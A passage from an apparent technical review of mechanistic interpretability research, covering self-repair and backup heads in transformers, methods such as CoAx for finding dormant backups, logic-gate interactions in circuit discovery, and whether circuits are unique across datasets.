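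Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they regard the result as a rough indication. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the figure is best read as evidence that rescaling is a substantial cause of self-repair.

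A similar effect occurs inside attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example with three tokens that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher ablates the first token's score, softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only when the researcher ablates the first two tokens' scores together.

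Gradients fail here for the same reason. Let *s*ⱼ be the weight on token *j*, and *g*ⱼ the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. The gradient for the token's score is

*s*ⱼ × sum over other tokens *k* of *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

When every token with an appreciable weight contributes equally, each difference is either zero or multiplied by a tiny weight, so the gradient almost vanishes. A method like EAP then gives a low score to the earlier components that directed the head's attention to those tokens. The paper reports such cases in every input it examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset, though the counts also depend on the thresholds chosen.

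Its proposed remedy, a method called GIM, flattens the softmax while computing gradients, which approximates ablating several scores at once. GIM also holds the LayerNorm factor fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On the MIB benchmark, GIM's circuits averaged 2.13 for the area under the faithfulness curve, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG, but GIM did no better than EAP-IG on CMD. The softmax correction may not be the main reason for the improvement, because in a separate test, which scored input words instead of edges, leaving it out usually did less harm than leaving out either of the other two changes.

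### Suppression that weakens

Normalisation leaves much of the repair unexplained, and much of the rest looks like partial erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

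Some self-repair can be traced to individual neurons. When a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron in that layer that compensated most for the loss was, on most tokens, one that had been lowering the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. A small number of neurons can have a large effect. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensate on different text. No neuron in the Pythia layer was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of repairing neurons for one prompt will probably be wrong for the next. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

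Researchers know most about suppression by attention heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Its behaviour on "All's fair in love and" shows what it does:

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be "love", copying it from the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
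3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on predictions across a large sample of web text. In the indirect-object task, the same head lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have just raised it. When the name movers are ablated, the head has little to suppress. They calculated that the two negative heads account for 39% of the resulting self-repair.

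Backup heads copy names, as the name movers do, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. Ablating the name movers removes this effect, so the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its logit. It is unclear which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly raises the predicted name's logit from the backup heads' input, and most of the heads hardly changed, so those heads must be using some other part.

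Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how much each cause contributes on this task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result exactly:

fall in logit difference = lost direct contribution − weaker suppression − response of other components − effect of rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this and other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. In the Pythia family, the balance depended on size. The researchers compared the models at equal damage, a loss of 0.5 logits of direct contribution:

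| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair from weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Total repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smaller model more than made up for the loss of the heads, while the larger one lost most of what they had contributed. The larger model had less suppression for the removal to release, and the combined response of its other heads was also weak. This suggests that ablation measures a head's direct effect more accurately in larger models, at least for one task with templated sentences.

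The larger model still had backup heads, though. After slightly heavier damage, the net response from its other heads was only 0.07 logits, but the loss grew by about 0.30 when the researchers prevented selected backup heads from responding. Covering 90% of the helpful responses took one head in Pythia-1B and 34 in Pythia-12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses from so many heads may partly cancel one another, but they have not tested this. If so, the larger model's backup behaviour would be harder to find head by head, even though its overall effect is smaller.

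Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu extend the idea of suppression in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), arguing that what looks like an emergency response is usually a fixed relationship between two components that was already operating before any ablation. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so its result would look the same whether the later component switched on suddenly or responded in proportion all along.

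They therefore changed the signal by degrees. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried about half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set those neurons to chosen levels λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units (mostly single neurons or parts of attention heads) contributed to the verdict. The contribution was close to a straight line:

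contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is the strength of its connection to them. A unit with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 at the normal level and 0.2 at the midpoint. In an ablation study, the unit would appear to have switched from hindering the answer to helping it, but it follows the same rule throughout.

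Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three levels also predicted contributions at levels in between, with an R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

This is good evidence that much self-repair needs no special backup mode, but weaker evidence that none of it does. Three of the ten heads did not fit, and Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for components in general. A fixed relationship can also go undetected in the intact model. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing at the normal level and 0.5 at the midpoint, so ablating it in the intact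 model would suggest that it has no role in the task.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

Suppression also occurs between whole layers during ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which layers write to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Similarities between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

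To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, the researchers scaled up the previous layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the scaling. When they removed the contribution entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, began to write in the direction of the missing contribution, much as in self-repair. Among the directions that a layer wrote to most strongly, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others.

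Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes features for several interpretations of a token, and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the ones that don't fit. They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, the next layer removes some of the features that researchers find in a layer's output.

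This correction happens mostly between neighbouring layers. It occurs on nearly every token in the intact model, and the usual graphs already include those edges, so it isn't a distant mechanism in the sense that matters for circuit searches. It also can't explain self-repair in general, because researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 is one of the two model families without this correction (the other is Microsoft's Phi).

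### Why models repair themselves

McGrath and colleagues conjectured that the ability to survive ablation might help a language model during training, which could explain why the model uses parameters for it even though no user ablates its heads. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that can cope with the loss would learn more smoothly, even without dropout. They called this "natural dropout". Testing the conjecture would require intervening during training, but the studies of repair described here used fully trained models or saved training checkpoints.

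Rushing and Nanda favour a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the answer and that many layers act to reduce its remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to perform the same function. The earliest one performs it and leaves a signal in the stream that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head can perform the function instead.

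Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits this hypothesis well. The backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, so they do more than replace missing heads. When the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names in the indirect-object task too. The researchers also added a head's output to its own input. Some heads then wrote less, as the hypothesis predicts if their output marks a task as complete. But others wrote more, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

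Their main counterexample was induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. In informal observations, these heads did not seem to be repaired. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports how much of the benefit from repeated text disappeared when the five strongest induction heads were ablated in each of several models. The loss ranged from 63.7% in one model down to 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The remaining benefit could come from heads that increased their output or from other induction heads that were already active, and the totals don't show which. Either way, removing only the five strongest heads would make induction look unimportant in the larger GPT-2 models.

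The third possibility is that self-repair is only a by-product of things models do for other reasons. Rescaling is the clearest case because it follows from arithmetic, but estimates of its importance vary. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30%. The difference in method probably contributes to this gap. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which tends to shrink the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which need not change the stream's size.

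Suppression may also be useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues propose that it prevents overconfidence or corrects a tendency to copy words too readily. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence for a corrective role when they read off the model's preferred answer after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name overshot its final level and then fell back. In the two largest, it was highest at the output, and these models also had less suppression to release. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which is consistent with suppression correcting the overshoot but doesn't establish it.

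The by-product account has the most direct evidence, because researchers have measured how much of the repair comes from rescaling and how much from weaker suppression. It is least convincing for the backup heads, which actively copy the missing name. The iterative inference hypothesis fits these heads better, although nobody has identified the signal a later head would use to detect that the job is already done.

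## Why testing components one at a time cannot reveal a dormant backup

A dormant backup has little effect in the intact model but supports the behaviour once other components are gone. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after ablating all three name movers together, and ablating heads one at a time would not have revealed them. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's other 141 heads by how much ablating each one alone changed the output on the indirect-object task, and none of the eight known backups were in the top 20.

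### A dormant backup and an irrelevant component

Suppose a model's output is

output = *s* + 0.7(1 − *s*)*b*

where *s* is the main component and *b* is its backup. Both equal 1 in the intact model, and ablation sets them to 0. As long as *s* is 1, the factor (1 − *s*) is 0 and *b* adds nothing.

| Components ablated | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *s* | 0.7 | 0.3 |
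| *s* and *b* | 0 | 1 |

Ablating *b* doesn't change the output while *s* is present, but it lowers the output by 0.7 once *s* is gone. Testing components one at a time also understates the role of *s*, which supplies the whole output in the intact model but seems to contribute only 0.3.

The model could have a third component, *n*, which also equals 1 in the intact model but does not appear in the formula. Ablating *n* alone does not change the output, and neither does ablating *b* alone. Both gradients are also 0 in the intact model, because the output changes with *b* at a rate of 0.7(1 − *s*), where *s* = 1, and does not depend on *n*. Any score calculated from a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone is therefore the same for *b* and *n*. Using more prompts won't distinguish them if *s* equals 1 on all of those prompts.

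Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof uses the same formula with 1 in place of 0.7, so the backup replaces the main component perfectly. Ablating *s* alone then has no effect either, so a one-at-a-time search would discard both components.

The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not how common they are in trained models. It also covers only scores that treat each component separately and leave the rest of the model intact. If a researcher lowers *s* and *b* together from 1 to 0, the gradient for *b* averages 0.35, while the gradient for *n* stays at 0. Methods that change several components together can therefore detect some backups.

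### Measuring each component twice

The method that Gong and colleagues propose is conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher begins with a set *S* of components that are already known to matter, such as the name movers. For every other component *u*, the researcher measures how the logits change when *u* alone is ablated, then ablates all of *S* and measures how much further the logits change when *u* goes too. The score is

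score of *u* = size of *u*'s effect with *S* ablated − size of *u*'s effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises every logit equally has a size of 0, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction matters because it roughly cancels the effects of components that are important with or without *S*. In the example above, if the size is the change in output, *b* scores 0.7 and *n* scores 0.

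The score detects interaction. Ablating *s* and *b* together has an effect of 1, but their separate effects add up to only 0.3, so the interaction is 0.7. Measurements on GPT-2 small show the same pattern. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and ablating all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. The backups' joint effect therefore rises from 0.30 to 1.02 once the name movers are gone.

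Interactions can also involve more than two components. Consider a model with two main components and one backup:

output = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *b*)

The output stays at 1 until a researcher ablates all three components, then drops to 0. Ablating any one component alone has no effect, and every pair has an interaction of 0, so testing all the pairs would also reveal nothing. The whole effect is a third-order interaction, which appears only when the researcher ablates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and then tests *b*.

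Gong and colleagues prove that, for any *u* and *S*,

effect of *u* with *S* ablated = effect of *u* alone + all interactions between *u* and members of *S*

The last term includes interactions with single members of *S*, with pairs, and so on up to the whole set. With three name movers, each head has seven such interactions. CoAx measures their sum without calculating each one, but interactions that push the logits in opposite directions can cancel out.

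### Finding the known backups

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as *S* and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| EAP-IG, adapted to heads and changing one layer at a time | 0.581 |
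| AtP\*, a refined form of attribution patching | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers ablated, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

AtP\* was the best of the attribution scores that use only the intact model. When the researchers calculated AtP\* before and after ablating the name movers, ranking heads by the change scored 0.938. Comparing the two states evidently matters much more than whether the method uses gradients or real ablations. Higher-order interactions also seem to matter little in this circuit, since a version of CoAx that summed only the pairwise interactions scored 0.927.

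To test whether any damage of this size would activate the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. With the 16 closest matches as *S*, the average score was about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

The labels could also favour CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, but contribute little to the answer. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444.

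The ranking is still far from a clean list of backups. Only four of the eight known backups were in CoAx's top eight, and six were in its top 20. Some of the other heads near the top may be unlabelled backups. When the researchers ablated the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. When they held the eight known backups fixed instead, it fell by a further 0.57.

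Incompleteness here is the gap between how much a circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are ablated. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit cut this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The ranking without the subtraction did even better, at 0.18, although its top eight included only one known backup. A small gap therefore does not show that a researcher has found the right heads. This test is also much easier than the original definition of completeness, which covers every subset of the circuit.

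Some measurements of the intact model find the backups about as well as CoAx does. Heads whose output rises and falls with the name movers' output tend to be backups, and ranking heads by this correlation gives 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gives 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because both scores use relationships between a head and something else in the model. They require the researcher to know which heads are the name movers, or what name movers do.

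### Evidence from other models and mechanisms

Nobody has labelled the backups in other models, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight of them, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They ablated each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads that CoAx had selected, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated text. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the same four heads and ten random ones. The average ratio was 6.7, though one Qwen model with a ratio of 22 raised it considerably. In five of the eight, adding CoAx's ten heads to the ablation also did more damage than adding the ten next strongest induction heads.

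AtP\* did about as well, with an average ratio of 6.9, although it uses only the intact model. Its disadvantage in GPT-2 small therefore did not appear in this test. One reason may be that a method scores well on the test by finding any heads that help with induction, including those already active, so it can do well without finding a dormant backup.

The researchers tested for repair more directly in GPT-2 small. They ablated four different groups of heads, including the S-inhibition and induction heads, and measured each remaining head's repair by preventing that head from responding. They tested each group on three types of prompt. CoAx's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. For mechanisms other than the name movers, CoAx is at best a weak guide to which heads will compensate.

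### AND, OR and additive gates

The interactions in these examples resemble a logical OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes three ways in which a component can combine its inputs:

- AND gate: the component affects the output only if all its inputs are present.
- OR gate: it has nearly its full effect if any one input is present.
- ADDER gate: its effect grows with each input.

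Whether a search finds these inputs depends on the direction of patching. Researchers call it noising when they spoil activations in a run on the original prompt, and denoising when they restore them in a run on the contrasting prompt. The paper gives an example of each gate from GPT-2 small, measuring the receiving component's effect on the output as a KL divergence:

| Gate | Both inputs kept | One kept | Neither kept | Inputs found by |
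|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 | Noising |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | Denoising |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0 | Both |

Noising misses the OR gate because removing one input lowers the effect only from 0.28 to 0.27, and denoising misses the AND gate because restoring one input does almost nothing.

ACDC does slightly better than this because it makes its cuts permanent. After it cuts one input of an OR gate, the other becomes essential, so it keeps exactly one, and the order of the search determines which. Gradient methods such as EAP usually miss both. The paper illustrates the reason with a toy OR gate,

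output = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the sum of two inputs that each equal 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is 1 when *x* is 2 and is still 1 when *x* is 1, so the gradient in the intact model is 0 for both inputs.

Running a search in both directions takes at most twice as much compute and helps classify the edges. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need to produce circuits of about the same size, or many ADDER edges end up in the wrong class. In the indirect-object circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, and AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs.

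Denoising would find the backup in the first example of this section without any knowledge of *s*. Starting from *s* = *b* = 0, restoring *b* raises the output from 0 to 0.7. This works because *b* equals 1 in the intact model and only its influence is missing. Denoising a head, however, restores the output that the head had in the intact run, so it recovers very little from a backup that wrote very little in that run. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups directly contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were ablated, so restoring their intact outputs would recover only about a third of what they can contribute. Restoring the inputs to these heads might work better, because the heads could then compute new outputs.

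The three gates also don't cover every possibility. The paper acknowledges that comparing the two circuits can't identify an XOR gate, which responds when exactly one of its two inputs is active.

### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups in a different task, distinguishing people from inanimate causes, and found none. A model should continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". They scored each model by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

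They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness contained 1.7% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. They then removed each circuit and ran the search again on the remaining edges. The second search should have found any compact backup, but the best new circuit in any of the four models recovered only 0.04% of the behaviour.

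Removing far fewer edges had almost the same result. After the researchers removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, a new search recovered at most 5.6%. Removing any of the other sets of 20 high-ranking edges they tried left faithfulness at 58% or more, so the top 20 were unusually important.

This is good evidence against a compact backup that could take over from the whole circuit. Punzo and colleagues caution that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over a much larger set of edges, or a backup that the search would find only with different data or a different objective.

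The choice of edges is another reason for caution. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer had one of the highest scores in these circuits, so the removed edges probably included it. A backup in a later layer would then have lost information about the verb. The researchers also replaced the removed edges' values with those from the contrasting prompt, so these edges carried evidence for the wrong answer, which a weak backup might not outweigh. Ablating the name movers is less disruptive because it removes only the last step of the circuit and leaves the earlier heads in place. The closest equivalent for animacy would be to remove only the late MLP layers, which write most of the preference to the logits.

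### Choosing what to remove first

CoAx needs a starting set, and Gong and colleagues describe finding one automatically as a separate problem. The set doesn't have to be complete, since supplying only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94. Including unrelated heads did more harm, as adding four to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have no labelled backups to check whether a starting set was good.

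Trying every possible set of heads is practical only when the sets are very small. One complete CoAx ranking took about 6 seconds on GPT-2 small and 6 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, using a single GPU and 48 prompts. At those speeds, using each head as the starting set would take about 14 minutes on GPT-2 small and four days on the Llama model. Using every set of three heads would take about a month on GPT-2 small and about 2,000 years on the Llama model, whose 1,024 heads form 178 million such sets. A search of every three-head set would still miss a backup that becomes active only after four heads are removed.

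A better algorithm might avoid trying every set, but there are limits to what any algorithm can guarantee. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many problems that researchers try to solve when studying circuits. One is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the model's output on a single input. Another is to measure the redundancy behind a behaviour by checking whether it survives the ablation of each set of neurons below a given size.

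They proved that many of these questions are NP-hard. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no algorithm can answer them for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Some questions about how a circuit behaves on all possible inputs belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Limiting the number of layers does not generally remove the difficulty, and many of the questions remain hard even to answer approximately.

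These proofs concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, which are one part of a transformer. A trained language model may have regularities that make its circuits much easier to find than in the worst case. But the proofs imply that a fast and exact search would have to rely on such regularities, and researchers would need to show that the model has them.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified questions that are easy to answer. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. A researcher can list the components in any order and look for a point where adding the next one turns an unfaithful circuit into a faithful one. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds such a point among the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small in about 15 tests.

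The guarantee is correspondingly weak, because the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a slower algorithm that finds circuits in which each component is individually necessary. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components, reaching about a billion for GPT-2 small's edges. The resulting circuit can still leave out a backup, because a circuit can be faithful without one.

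## Whether a task has one circuit, and whether it holds on other inputs

If several circuits can each be faithful, searches for the same behaviour on two datasets may return different ones. Further tests would be needed to show that each search missed part of the model, or that the model uses different mechanisms for the two datasets. Even if a search returns the same circuit every time on one kind of sentence, that circuit could still fail to explain the model on inputs outside its dataset, such as another kind of sentence.

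### Counting the explanations of a small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation of a behaviour able to meet the usual standards. They trained networks small enough that they could list every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. In that network, 85 circuits had perfect accuracy when run alone, with the rest of the network removed.

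Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. Take a neuron that outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats any output above 0.25 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. Both interpretations fit the neuron perfectly, but they imply different accounts of what the next layer does. The team found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for the steps of each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 possible placements between them.

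Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from either result.

The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement between explanations, because adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit, and because some circuits that pass a test of accuracy would probably fail a test of completeness. A completeness test would not settle whether a neuron computes OR or AND, though. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. They also discuss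 a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each one lets researchers predict or control the model. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a behaviour, but less helpful for finding out whether an explanation has left anything out.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained language models. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. It should then produce the sixth word. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control that drew words in proportion to their natural frequency. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words each time. The models ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion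 parameters, and the runs produced 75 circuits.

Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing it reduced the model's accuracy to 0.4% or less. Overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was slightly lower between bands than within them, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

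To test this, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions (the strict core), added further edges from one condition's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition the edges came from

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. If the edges were specialised, the ratio would be well below 1. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by about 1 point.

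| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy recovered by strict core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 0.81 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 0.93 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 0.96 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 0.94 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 0.97 |

In the largest model, the strict core recovered little of the circuits' accuracy. A looser core, made up of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model above 70M parameters.

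Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' data as on its own. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several edges could do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which ones ACDC keeps. They don't claim to have shown that the model contains several independent pathways. Removing any one circuit almost eliminated copying, so the circuits are probably not wholly separate alternatives like the two parallel circuits joined by an OR.

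One of their tests, which did not depend on circuits, replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the stream from a prompt in another band. In models above 70M, the output changed to the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Researchers commonly keep every outgoing edge of a circuit's components when they evaluate it, which can hide such differences in structure. This practice inflated the accuracy of the 1.4B model's strict core by 85 points, from 12% with only the core's own edges to about 97%.

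### Would these tests detect a real difference?

To check that their method could detect two distinct mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to give an answer it had memorised for the given token and ignore the rest of the prompt. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer and memorised answers depended on the MLPs in those same layers.

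In all six models, the method separated the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges found only for one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was −0.06). This control shows that the method can detect specialisation. But a split between attention heads and MLPs is a large difference, and the researchers used only models that had already shown it. The method might still miss a subtler division that arose naturally in a language model.

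The frequency result has other limits. The study tested one family of models and varied only word frequency. Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, where they could match three bands for word length. Transfer efficiency between those bands was 0.94 to 0.99. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there, so that pattern may be specific to copying. In the copying task, edges also had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition. The advantage vanished under zero ablation, but it also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, where a small advantage would be hard to see. The study also could not detect specialisation among the features inside a component.

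### The same edge at different positions

ACDC either kept or removed each edge at all positions in the prompt. So if the model used an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, a circuit containing that edge would still transfer between bands.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much a search loses by ignoring positions. They used EAP to score GPT-2 small's edges on the indirect-object task. Letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing only the sample of sentences changed 3.9%. Adding up scores across positions can also overrate an edge, because one with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

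Their own method scores each edge separately at each position, along with the links that attention heads make between positions. To combine sentences of different lengths, it divides each one into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Another language model can propose the labels. On the year task, circuits found this way had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. On the indirect-object task, they were also smaller for a given level of faithfulness, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

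The extra precision makes the explanation more local, because it covers only sentences in which the labelled spans occur in the same order. A sentence with its parts rearranged needs a separate analysis. Haklay and colleagues also found that labels people had designed for GPT-2 small did slightly worse on the Llama model than automatically generated labels, so the best way to divide a sentence may depend on the model.

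### Families of prompts

Word order affects the indirect-object circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. They used 15 wordings and both orders of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave".

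The ACC++ method starts from the components that write the answer and explains why each attention head attends to a particular token. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution into the directions that the head's weights respond to. It removes the most important pieces until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, then does the same for the heads that wrote those pieces. This takes one run of the model and no contrasting prompt.

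In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. The two clusters in GPT-2 small shared many parts, including one of the name movers, so a list of components would make the two mechanisms look the same. But that name mover received very different signals in each cluster. When the indirect object was the second name, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automated procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object came first, that signal couldn't identify it, and the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

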